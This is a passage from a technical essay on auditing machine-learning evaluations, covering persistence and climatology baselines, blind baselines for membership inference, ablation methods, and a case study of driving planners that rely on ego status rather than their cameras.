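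Without the persistence figures, the 12-month forecasts would look like the best of the three. In fact they add the least. Ahnaf and Sarkar express this with a skill score, which compares the mean squared errors (MSE) of the model and of persistence:

skill = 1 − MSE_model / MSE_persistence = 1 − (1 − R²_model) / (1 − R²_persistence)

A skill score of 0 means a model does no better than persistence, which repeats the last value. The best model's skill score was 0.41 for the 3-month window and 0.35 for the 6-month window. For the 12-month window it was 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.30, and two of the five models did worse than persistence on average. According to a review that Ahnaf and Sarkar cite, 20–25% of drought studies that use deep learning report no explicit baseline, so their readers can't make this comparison.

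However, beating persistence doesn't prove that a model used the weather data. Persistence uses only the last value of the index, whereas all five models received earlier values too, along with rainfall, temperature and other weather data. Those earlier values add information, since for the 12-month index, the value 13 months back still has a correlation of 0.40 with the current one after accounting for the months in between. A model trained only on the index's history would probably beat persistence too, and only the gap between that model and the full one would measure what the weather data contribute.

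Persistence also gets worse as the forecast reaches further ahead, which makes it easier to beat. The XGBoost model had the highest skill in the study, 0.44, when forecasting the 3-month index three months ahead. Its R² was −0.115, slightly worse than a constant forecast at the average, while persistence had fallen to −0.989. A forecast that stays near the average avoids large errors but gives no warning of a drought. XGBoost predicted none of the 119 drought months in the test period, and persistence predicted 22.

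For longer forecasts, a better baseline is climatology, the average value for the time of year, which uses only the calendar as a proxy. *BG4Sea* (Martinez Balbontin, Charantonis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts nutrients, plankton and carbon in the world's oceans up to six months ahead. At six months, its forecasts for the biology group, such as plankton and chlorophyll, have an R² of 0.791, while climatology alone scores 0.821. Persistence scores −0.203 because the season is the opposite one six months later, so the system looks excellent if persistence is the only baseline.

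To measure what the system adds to the calendar, Martinez Balbontin and colleagues also report the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average. For biology at six months, it is 0.091, where 0 means no relationship. They attribute the contrast to the strong seasonal cycle, which accounts for most of the variance. The system predicts only departures from the seasonal average, and the average is added back before R² is calculated, so R² includes seasonal variation that the system didn't have to predict.

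R² can also obscure modest success. For nutrients and oxygen at six months, it is almost the same for the full system (0.974) as for climatology (0.973). But the system's anomaly correlation is 0.280, against 0.215 for persistence, so it predicts some of the departures from climatology. Martinez Balbontin and colleagues describe these scores as an upper bound, because the system was given the physical state of the sea surface for the month it was forecasting. When it had to forecast the surface as well, the anomaly correlation for nutrients and oxygen dropped to 0.158, below persistence.

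### Telling training data apart without the model

Membership inference means telling whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted works or leaked test questions. It is meant to rely on the model's behaviour, such as how confidently it predicts the words of a text. Because many companies keep their training data secret, researchers build test sets from texts that a model probably trained on (members) and texts that it probably didn't train on, often because they are newer (non-members).

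Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested baselines that never query the model on eight such test sets. One baseline extracts the dates a text mentions and guesses "member" if all of them fall before a cutoff. Another learns which words are typical of members, using 80% of the texts for training and the rest for testing. A third picks short phrases that are common in members and rare in non-members. On every test set, one of these baselines beat the best published attack by at least a small margin.

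| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| ArXiv, all months against one | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| ArXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
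| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal ArXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |

In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. Checking the dates alone found 52.3% of the members, more than the best attack found. Even a one-month gap leaves traces in the text. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from a conference with a March deadline.

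Some of these comparisons are less convincing than others. The Gutenberg test set is not public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, and the two scores come from similar but not identical data. On BookMIA, the word classifier could rely on authors and characters that also appeared in its training data. When the training and test data shared no authors, its AUROC fell to 0.803, below the best attack's score.

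Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations provide no evidence about whether the attacks extract information from a model. The attacks may still work, since an attack could detect a real trace of training and still score lower than a date check when dates are such a strong proxy in these test sets. Testing this requires running the attacks on members and non-members that differ only in membership. Das and colleagues recommend using models with a clear split between training and test data, such as those trained on a random part of a known collection.

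Later test sets mostly had the same flaw. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, extended the blind baselines to images and found an AUROC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, a newer version of WikiMIA, and 0.991 on VL-MIA-Flickr, a set of photographs. The best attacks had scored 0.998 and 0.942. On WikiMIA-hard, the baseline reached only 0.577, against 0.640 for the best attack, so some of that attack's performance may come from real membership inference. For their own experiments, Emelyanov and colleagues split existing datasets at random instead of using ready-made test sets.

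Emelyanov and colleagues also describe LAION-MI, which pairs images with captions, as mostly unaffected. Their baseline used the images and found 1.11% of the dataset's members at a 1% false alarm rate, about what guessing would achieve. Das and colleagues had found 8.9% using the captions. The two results are compatible because a test set can pass a proxy-only test on one input and fail it on another. An auditor who reports a pass should therefore also report which inputs the baseline received.

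### Real knowledge or a pattern in the dataset

Defenders of a benchmark can reply that a blind model may already know the answer. A person could give a good estimate of the height of a refrigerator in a video without watching it. Brown and colleagues call this a knowledge-based shortcut and distinguish it from a statistical one, such as guessing 2 on the counting questions in VSI-Bench because many of the answers are 2. Knowing how tall refrigerators are is useful outside the benchmark, unlike knowing that the answer is usually 2.

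Their procedure helps to tell the two apart, because the score before training reflects what a model had already learned and the gain reflects what it learns from the test set. As further evidence, they report that in one family of models, blind scores on MMMU rose with the size of the language model, as one would expect if larger models know more, while blind scores on VSI-Bench stayed flat.

The evidence for knowledge on MMMU is still not conclusive. Qwen2-7B learned nothing from the test set when scored by probabilities, but a stronger model might have found patterns that it missed. When scored by correct answers, Qwen2-7B itself gained 5.4 points on MMMU, about the same as on MMStar.

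A third possible reason for a high score before training is that MMMU is public, so the model may have seen its questions and answers in pretraining. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro did better on two benchmarks when the prompt mentioned the benchmark's name. They take this as a sign that models have learned the structure of such datasets, partly from leaked test questions. Brown and colleagues' procedure can't separate such memory from knowledge of the subject, because both raise the score before training.

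Even if all of it is knowledge, the benchmark still supports only some claims. A model can legitimately use knowledge to pass an exam that contains images, but a question it can answer from knowledge alone is not evidence that it understands images.

The defence fails completely in membership inference. A baseline can correctly date a text to 2016, but its answer provides no evidence about the model, because it would be the same for a model that had never trained on that text.

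## Removing a predictor by retraining, shuffling or blanking

In an ablation, evaluators remove the proxy from a model's input and measure how far the score drops. They do this to find out how well a model could do without the proxy and how much a particular trained model depends on it. A proxy-only baseline doesn't measure either.

Evaluators can remove a predictor in two ways. In a retraining ablation, they train a new model without the input and compare its score with the original's. In a test-time ablation, they keep the trained model and blank, shuffle or replace the input during the test. The two can give very different results. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took the photographs in ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each with the average colour. The usual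 model, trained on intact photographs, scored 76.68% on intact test photographs and 0.5% on the damaged ones. New models trained on damaged photographs scored 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was enough for most of the task, so the 0.5% score is a poor measure of how much useful information was lost.

### What each operation measures

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods of explaining models differ in only three choices: how they remove an input, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effects of removing different sets of inputs. A benchmark audit normally measures the benchmark's own score, so the other two choices matter most.

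With *y* and *p* again standing for the target and the proxy, let *x* be all the other inputs together and *f* the model trained on *x* and *p*. *L* is the loss, such as the squared error, and E stands for the average over test records. A retraining ablation produces a new model *h* that never receives *p*:

retraining cost = E[L(y, h(x))] − E[L(y, f(x, p))]

Statisticians know this as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, "covariate" being another word for predictor. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed it under that name, using the absolute error on new records as the loss. A test-time ablation keeps *f* and feeds it a substitute value *p*\*:

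test-time cost = E[L(y, f(x, p\*))] − E[L(y, f(x, p))]

| Operation | What takes the place of *p* | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing; the new model *h* has no such input | How well can a model of this kind do without the input? |
| Blanking | A fixed value such as 0, a black image or an empty field | How does this model cope if the input fails in this way? |
| Filling with the mean | The average of *p* | How well does this model do if the input stops varying? |
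| Shuffling | The value of *p* from another record, picked at random | How much does this model lose if the input is wrong? |
| Conditional sampling | A random value that is plausible given *x* | How much does this model lose if the input adds nothing to the others? |

Shuffling, or permutation importance, is the most popular of these methods because it needs only a trained model and a few extra predictions. Conditional sampling is harder because the evaluator has to model how *p* depends on *x*. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) describes one way to do this, which is to predict *p* from *x* by regression and add the prediction error from another record. This works if the errors do not depend on *x*.

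### Retraining and the information a proxy adds

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the cross-entropy. The lowest cross-entropy that any model can reach from a given set of inputs equals the uncertainty about the target that those inputs leave, written H(Y | inputs). If both *f* and *h* reach this minimum, the retraining cost is

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, P) = I(Y; P | X)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information: what the proxy adds about the target for a model that already has the other inputs. Covert and colleagues derive the connection between loss and information under the assumption that the models are optimal. Real models fall short of that. If the losses of *f* and *h* exceed their minimums by d_f and d_h, then

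retraining cost = I(Y; P | X) + d_h − d_f

A badly trained *h* therefore makes the proxy look more valuable than it is.

For a target that someone calculated from *p*, I(Y; X | P) is 0, so retraining without the intended evidence costs nothing.

For squared error, Du and colleagues prove that retraining and conditional sampling measure the same thing if the models are ideal and the evaluator halves the increase in error from conditional sampling. Halving is needed because the original prediction and the prediction made with the substitute value vary independently around the same average, so their expected squared difference is twice their variance. With other loss functions, the two measures may differ.

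### A worked example

Suppose a model has to estimate a car's speed *s* from a speedometer reading *p* and a rough camera-based estimate *x*. In standardised units, *s* has mean 0 and variance 1. The reading *p* is *s* plus noise with variance 0.01, and *x* is *s* plus independent noise with variance 1.

The best linear model weights each input by the inverse of its noise variance, which is 100 for *p* and 1 for *x*. The spread of *s* itself adds another 1 to the denominator:

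ŝ = (100p + x) / 102, with R² = 1 − 1/102 = 0.9902

The best model using only *p* has an R² of 1 − 1/101, or 0.9901, and the best model using only *x* has an R² of 1 − 1/2, or 0.50. The table gives the R² after each operation.

| Operation | Applied to *p* | Applied to *x* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9902 | 0.9902 |
| Retraining without the input | 0.50 | 0.9901 |
| Filling with the mean | 0.02 | 0.9900 |
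| Shuffling | −0.95 | 0.9898 |
| Conditional sampling, one draw per record | 0.01 | 0.9900 |

Shuffling *p* gives the model the speedometer reading of another car, which it trusts almost completely. In a linear model, the expected increase in squared error is

2 × weight² × variance of the input = 2 × (100/102)² × 1.01 = 1.94

Subtracting this from 0.9902 gives −0.95, far worse than always guessing the average speed.

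With *p* fixed at its mean, the model's estimates depend only on *x*. The model still gives *x* a weight of 1/102, although the right weight is now 1/2, so its estimates stay close to the average and R² is 0.02. A model retrained without *p* uses the right weight and reaches an R² of 0.50. The difference is what the original model could have learned from the images but didn't, because the speedometer made it unnecessary.

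Shuffling *x* worsens the model's score by only about 0.0004, which accurately reflects that this model barely uses the images. The images alone explain half the variance in speed, so the small change does not mean they contain little information about it.

Conditional sampling of *p* appears to contradict retraining, with an R² of 0.01 instead of 0.50. The cost is 0.98, however, and half of that is 0.49, the same as the cost of retraining. The two agree even more directly if the evaluator averages the model's predictions over many draws before scoring them. The average value of *p* given *x* is *x*/2, so the averaged prediction is

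(100 × x/2 + x) / 102 = x/2

which is exactly the retrained model. This is an instance of a general result in Covert and colleagues: averaging an optimal model's predictions over the conditional distribution of the missing input reproduces the optimal model for the inputs that remain.

In a Gaussian example like this one, the information that an input adds also follows from the two R² values:

I = ½ log₂[(1 − R² without the input) / (1 − R² with it)]

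The speedometer adds 2.84 bits to the images, and the images add 0.007 bits to the speedometer.

### A second proxy hides the first

Suppose the car also has a satellite-based speed reading *q*, which is *s* plus independent noise with variance 0.02. The table gives the best possible R² for different sets of inputs.

| Inputs | R² | Cost of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q* and *x* | 0.9934 | – |
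| *p* and *q* (without *x*) | 0.9934 | 0.00004 |
| *p* and *x* (without *q*) | 0.9902 | 0.003 |
| *q* and *x* (without *p*) | 0.9808 | 0.013 |
| *x* (without *p* and *q*) | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Removing both proxies lowers the score by 0.49, about 31 times the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. The proxies are redundant, so when one is removed, the other can stand in for it. Removing any single input lowers the score by at most 0.013, so an auditor who removed one input at a time might wrongly conclude that the score doesn't depend on a proxy. Du and colleagues point out that if the two proxies were exact copies, removing either one and retraining wouldn't lower the score at all, even if the target depended on nothing else.

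Related proxies should therefore be removed as a group. In Neji and colleagues' audit of water-quality data, dropping the 20 altered copies hardly changed the score, because the original columns were still there. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that leave-one-covariate-out extends easily to groups.

To decide what belongs in a group, an auditor can start with inputs that predict the target in the same way on the sorting list, such as several sensors that measure the same quantity. A calculation can then catch the less obvious ones. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that in a linear model the cost of dropping an input is approximately

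weight² × the variance of the input that the other inputs cannot predict

In the example, *q* and *x* together predict *p* with an R² of 0.97, which corresponds to a variance inflation factor of 35. Dropping *p* alone was bound to look harmless because the other two inputs contain almost all of its information. After removing a group, the auditor can train a model to predict the removed proxy from the remaining inputs. If the model predicts it much better than the intended evidence should allow, those inputs probably include another proxy. Here, *x* alone predicts *p* with an R² of only 0.50.

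In images, neighbouring pixels are redundant in the same way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed parts of the photographs in a bird-recognition benchmark and retrained the model each time. With 90% of the pixels gone, accuracy was 62% if the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5% if they formed a single rectangle. With 50% gone, the figures were 71% and 28%. Scattered removal leaves almost every missing pixel with an intact neighbour, so an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a watermark has to remove the whole watermark.

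The order of removal matters for the same reason. Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026), in *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, trained neural networks to predict how much heat, moisture and momentum small weather systems carry up or down near the Gulf Stream. They sorted the inputs into six groups and retrained with different combinations. In one version, each prediction used only inputs from nearly the same height. Adding the air's vertical speed after all the other groups improved R² by up to 79%. Adding it directly to the basic group of winds, temperature and surface pressure improved R² by 588% to 906%, depending on the target.

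These percentages look dramatic partly because the basic group alone had an R² below 0.1. Still, adding vertical speed to that group accounted for nearly all of this version's skill. Ismaili and colleagues suspect that vertical speed contains too much information. They had averaged it from a detailed simulation, and the strongest updraughts in the averaged data were more than twice as fast as those in a comparable coarse simulation, the kind of model people would eventually use the network in.

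Some methods divide the credit among related inputs instead of removing them together. The Shapley value of an input is the average improvement from adding it to the model, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. For R² in the speed example, it is 0.42 for *p*, 0.41 for *q* and 0.17 for *x*, which add up to 0.9934 before rounding. These figures reveal both proxies, which single removal missed. But they don't predict the result of any actual removal. The credit for *x* is 0.17, but removing *x* from the full model lowers R² by only 0.00004, and a model with *x* alone would reach 0.50. An auditor who wants to know how well a model does without the proxies has to remove them.

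### Shuffling creates impossible inputs

The main objection to shuffling is that it combines values that never occur together. In an example from Hooker and Mentch, a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so it doesn't determine what the model should predict for them.

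In the speed example, shuffling makes such records common. The difference between the two readings *p* and *q* has a standard deviation of about 0.17 units. The readings differ by more than three times that amount in 0.3% of real records, but in about 72% of records after *p* is shuffled. Most of the test therefore uses combinations of readings that were rare in the model's training data.

A linear model applies the same formula even to combinations of values that shuffling creates and the training data lacks, so the rise in its error after shuffling still reflects its weights. Flexible models can behave quite differently on such combinations. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that depended on ten inputs with known weights, two of them strongly correlated. In random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked these two above three uncorrelated inputs with the same weight, and often above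 one with a larger weight. In linear models, it ranked them correctly.

A smaller simulation shows why. Only one of two correlated inputs affected the target, and a random forest fit this relationship well where it had training data. Elsewhere, its predictions were averages of the nearest training records and also changed with the irrelevant input. Shuffling that input moved test records into the regions without training data, so the predictions changed and the input appeared to matter.

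In an audit, this bias can exaggerate how much a model relies on the proxy. It can also exaggerate the model's reliance on the intended evidence, which is usually correlated with the proxy, and so make a shortcut look like a real skill.

The choice of method can also change the result on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs with a random forest. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it in the trained model, but as quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then trained a new model. They recommend retraining, conditional sampling or fitting a simpler model whose structure people can read. In their simulations, retraining and conditional sampling gave much the same ranking. Both methods avoid impossible records, but redundancy is still a problem because they lower the scores of correlated inputs. The most reliable check for redundancy they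 know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then retrain.

### Blanks are unfamiliar to the model

A fixed substitute value has a similar weakness. In the speed example, 0 was the average speed. If 0 were three units below the average, as it might be for cars on a motorway, blanking *p* would give the model a reading that almost certainly meant the car was standing still, and R² would be −8.6 instead of 0.02. Neither number is a better measure of importance, because they describe two different faults in the speedometer.

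In images, a black or grey patch may look unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the patch itself. Blurring looks more natural but leaves some of the information in place. Covert and colleagues do not count blurring as full removal, because a blurred mountain is still recognisable.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which only 4 of the 16 inputs carried information about the label. They blanked the other 12 first, yet the fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, probably because all 16 inputs shared a source of noise and the model had been using the uninformative ones to cancel it. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began blanking the informative inputs.

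Their method for images, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), puts the same blanks into the training and test images and trains a new model from scratch, which can then learn to ignore the blanks. This takes a lot of computation, since every set of removed inputs needs its own models. One option that Covert and colleagues describe takes less, because it trains a single model and blanks inputs at random throughout training. If the choice of blanks doesn't depend on the data and the model learns the task optimally, its predictions with an input blanked match those of a model retrained without that input. However, this option requires access to the training process, which an outside auditor may not have.

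### Retraining gives a different model

The drawback of retraining is that the new model may solve the task in another way. With *p*, *q* and *x* as inputs, retraining without *p* still gives an R² of 0.98, because the new model relies more on *q*. The original model can't make that adjustment, so shuffling *p* reduces its R² to 0.12. The original therefore depends heavily on the speedometer, although a model of the same kind doesn't need it.

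A retraining ablation thus mainly measures the data and the learning method. Song and colleagues show that its result can change for reasons unrelated to the original model. Remove-and-retrain was meant to test methods that mark which pixels a model relies on. Better markings should cause a larger drop in accuracy when those pixels are removed and the model is retrained. Song and colleagues blurred the markings, which can't add information about the model. But accuracy after retraining fell further in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred markings remove connected regions instead of scattered pixels.

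Retraining a model and testing a fixed one can also give different results about which inputs matter. In the climate study, retraining with the terms that describe how winds diverge produced large gains. But when Ismaili and colleagues applied SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to the fixed network with all inputs, these terms received almost no credit. Ismaili and colleagues suggest that the network relied on moisture and vertical speed when it had them. Similarly, Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, found that the log loss of a language model predicting choices in a simulated reward task worsened by 0.083 when the model was trained without the rewards, but by 0.194 when a fixed model received another participant's rewards.

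A retrained network also doesn't always extract everything from its inputs. Ismaili and colleagues found that adding horizontal temperature differences improved one prediction by 49%, although physical theory suggests that these are largely redundant with the wind profiles. One explanation they offer is that the theory breaks down at small scales. Another is that training doesn't find the best possible network, so a redundant input can make the task easier to learn without adding new information.

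### A protocol for an ablation

The two kinds of ablation measure different things, so an auditor with access to the training data and the trained model should run both.

1. **Set the groups in advance.** List the suspected proxies, put related ones together and write down which score will decide the matter. Choosing the groups after seeing the results makes it easy to find one whose removal looks harmless.
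2. **Remove inputs singly and in groups.** Retrain without each proxy, without each group and without all the groups. Also retrain without the intended evidence. In the speed example, the last comparison shows at once that the images contribute almost nothing to the full model.
3. **Tune every model equally.** Give each version the same training records, the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for stopping. Reusing settings that someone optimised for the full model puts the reduced one at a disadvantage and inflates the retraining cost. If the number of inputs affects the learner, shuffle the proxy in the training data and retrain instead of deleting the column.
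4. **Repeat with several random seeds.** Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each setting, and the ImageNet score with 90% of pixels removed varied by only ±0.13 points. A drop of one point would be convincing there, but not in a small medical dataset where one point is a single patient. Report the spread along with the average.
5. **Use more than one substitute at test time.** Compare the mean with shuffling and, if possible, with conditional sampling. Keep the values of a group together, so that *p* and *q* both come from the same other car. In time series, swap whole recordings, because shuffling single moments creates jumps that no sensor would produce.
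6. **Score subgroups separately.** An input can matter greatly in a few records and hardly affect the average. In the climate study, vertical speed mattered most during organised heavy rain, which made up 0.3% of the records. For a car, the natural subgroups are steady driving, braking and turning.
7. **Report the scores themselves as well as the differences.** Near the top of the scale, a small drop can hide a large change in error. When the model with three inputs loses *p*, R² falls by only 0.013, but the unexplained variance rises from 1/152 to 1/52, almost three times as much.

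## A worked audit of whether driving models use their cameras

Different research groups have together carried out nearly every step of such an audit on end-to-end planners, neural networks that turn camera images into a path for a self-driving car to follow. Around 2023, researchers commonly compared these planners on nuScenes, a public set of about 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The planner outputs six points for the car's path over the next three seconds, one every half second. Its L2 error is the distance in metres between these points and the human driver's path, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. Its collision rate is the share of plans that run into another road user.

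The suspected proxy is the car's ego status, meaning its own speed, acceleration and turning rate, which could give a planner a low error even if it has not understood the scene in its images. Ego status is a legitimate input, but where a car will be in three seconds depends mostly on how fast it is going now. At 10 metres per second, misjudging the speed by 10% moves the end of a three-second plan by 3 metres. Ego status also reflects the human driver's judgement of the scene, because a driver who has seen a red light is already braking.

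### Planning without images

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built AD-MLP, a small network that receives no images. Its 21 input numbers describe the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a driving command (left, straight or right). AD-MLP's average error was 0.29 m, against a published 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner of the time. AD-MLP collided slightly more often (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

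With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49 m, velocity to 0.35 m and the driving command to 0.29 m. The command leaks information about the future, because researchers computed it from the recorded drive. It is "left" or "right" if the car moved more than 2 m to that side within the next three seconds. A navigation system could tell a real car to turn left, but it couldn't know whether the car would move that far in that time. VAD also received a command, so this leak doesn't explain why AD-MLP did so well in comparison, but it probably lowers the errors of all planners that use the command.

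Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) turned this finding into a full audit in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*. They dropped the past positions, which a human driver had produced, from the network's inputs and called the result Ego-MLP. They also scored every planner with the same code and checked for collisions on a 0.1 m grid instead of the usual 0.5 m. Zhai and colleagues had found that the 0.5 m grid counted even the human driver's path as a collision in about 2% of samples.

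The table gives their main results. The last column shows the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, a measure that Li and colleagues added.

| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Speed only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | Yes | None | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
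| VAD | Yes | In the scene map | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD | Yes | In the scene map and planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | Yes | None | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | In the scene map | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | Yes | In the scene map and planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| BEV-Planner | Yes | None | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.26 |

With full ego status, VAD does no better on L2 error than a network without cameras. Without ego status, VAD and UniAD, another well-known planner, both do worse than a car that continues straight at its current speed.

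The rows marked "in the scene map" show how easily an auditor could miss a proxy. Both planners first convert the images into a map of the surroundings seen from above, and the standard component that does this also takes in ego status. The official version of UniAD had no ego status in its planner, so it looked like a purely camera-based system. Removing ego status from the mapping step raised UniAD's error from 0.66 m to 1.03 m. The same removal lowered the mapping component's object detection score only from 51.7 to 51.5, so perception tests would not have exposed the proxy.

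BEV-Planner, a deliberately simple planner by Li and colleagues, had an error of 0.55 m without ego status, so images can supply much of the information that the speed reading provides. A version given images from only a single moment did almost as well, with an error of 0.57 m, although one moment reveals little about how fast a car is moving. That version may have learned the usual speeds for different kinds of road.

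### Disturbing the inputs of a trained planner

Ego-MLP shows that a planner can manage without cameras on this benchmark, but it doesn't show whether VAD uses its cameras. To test that, Li and colleagues perturbed one input at a time in the trained VAD with full ego status.

| Disturbance | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
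| Simulated snow in the images | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 36.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its plans were on average only 0.09 m further from the human path. Blanking an input tends to exaggerate how much a model depends on it, so such a small loss is strong evidence that VAD barely used its cameras for this score. It did use them a little, since the share of plans with a collision over the full three seconds rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 valid samples.

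The false speeds had a far larger effect. When the speed input was zero, VAD planned to stay almost where it was, so its error was roughly the distance the human driver covered. Halving the speed or raising it by half produced about half that error, as expected of a planner that multiplies the given speed by time. The problem is VAD's weak response to losing its cameras. Its sensitivity to speed, which Li and colleagues regard as a safety risk, is not in itself a fault if the speedometer is reliable.

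Li and colleagues also checked whether the images contain useful information. When they blanked the images for a VAD model trained without ego status, its error rose from 1.25 m to 4.33 m. VAD can therefore learn to plan from images, but it did so only when it was trained without ego status, which is easier to use.

### Straight roads and the missing road edge

This was possible mainly because most of the driving in the benchmark is simple. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. An average over all samples is therefore a poor measure of how well a planner handles turns, where it needs to see the road.

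The two scores also didn't measure whether the car stayed on the road, so Li and colleagues added the road-edge measure. On that measure, Ego-MLP (2.93%) does worse than VAD (2.47%) and UniAD (1.59%) with full ego status, and the car that always goes straight does worst. A planner can also improve one score while becoming less safe. UniAD has an optional last step that moves its plans away from other vehicles, which cuts collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raises road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

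The new measure has blind spots of its own. VAD got its best road-edge result, 1.23%, when its speed input was zero, because a car that stays put never leaves the road. Blanking the cameras of the VAD without ego status left its average unchanged at 3.8%, but only because two changes cancelled out. In turns, crossings nearly doubled from 9.1% to 17.6%, while on straight stretches, which make up 87% of the test samples, they fell from 3.1% to 1.7%. (The appendix table has the two headings the wrong way round, as its text and the weighted averages show.)

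Li and colleagues point out that removing ego status from every planner would still leave the reliability of such research on nuScenes in question. Without ego status, their own BEV-Planner had about half of UniAD's L2 error but crossed the road edge more than twice as often. When they also trained it to recognise the road layout, crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but the L2 error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m. Ranking planners by L2 error would therefore have meant rejecting the version that crossed the road edge less often. The training also cut the collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%, but the many straight stretches outweighed this gain in the average.

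### From recordings to simulation

Open-loop evaluation scores plans against a recording. The next image always comes from where the human driver went, whatever the planner proposes, so the planner's mistakes never accumulate. In closed-loop evaluation, the plan moves the car and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up, which normally requires a simulator.

AD-MLP fails badly in closed loop. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, its driving score is 18.1 out of 100 and it completes none successfully. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 real intersections in the same simulator and found success rates of 1% for AD-MLP and 47% for UniAD.

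Yu and colleagues also scored the planners open-loop at these intersections, where AD-MLP's average error was 8.36 m and VAD's was 0.89 m. They conclude that open-loop tests are still useful if the scenes are varied enough. But the size of AD-MLP's error, already 4.98 m at one second ahead, suggests another cause. A plan that kept the current speed would miss by that much only if the car accelerated or braked at about 10 m/s², roughly an emergency stop. The network presumably hadn't learned to use its speed input properly, so its failure doesn't show how well ego status predicts the path at these intersections. VAD had a lower open-loop error than UniAD but succeeded less often in closed loop (35%), so the two kinds of test can rank planners differently.

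NAVSIM, now one of the most widely used benchmarks for end-to-end planners, lies between the two. It uses real recordings but leaves out scenes that a car could solve by holding its speed. The planner sees one moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds, which a simple simulation then carries out while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The score, called PDMS, has this form:

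PDMS = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × weighted average of (time to collision, progress, comfort)

The first two terms are multipliers, so a serious mistake removes most or all of the credit for a scene. NAVSIM v2 also makes the model plan again from artificial views of places the car might have reached, and lets the surrounding traffic react. On the first version, holding the current speed scores 20.7, a network given only ego status scores 66.4, and a human driver scores 94.8, so ego status alone was no longer enough to score well.

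### Driving from memory

A planner without cameras can still score well on NAVSIM if it also knows the place. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how far knowledge of the road gets a planner that can't see the traffic. They started from DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner that compresses its images into 64 vectors, proposes several paths and picks the one it rates highest. They then replaced the images with memories of earlier drives:

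1. They ran DrivoR's image encoder over the training drives and stored the resulting vectors with the car's position and heading.
2. For each test scene, they retrieved up to ten memories from within 20 m of the car, at most one per earlier drive.
3. They added the position of each memory relative to the car and compressed its 64 vectors into eight.
4. They gave these to the planner in place of the current images, together with ego status, and retrained it briefly.

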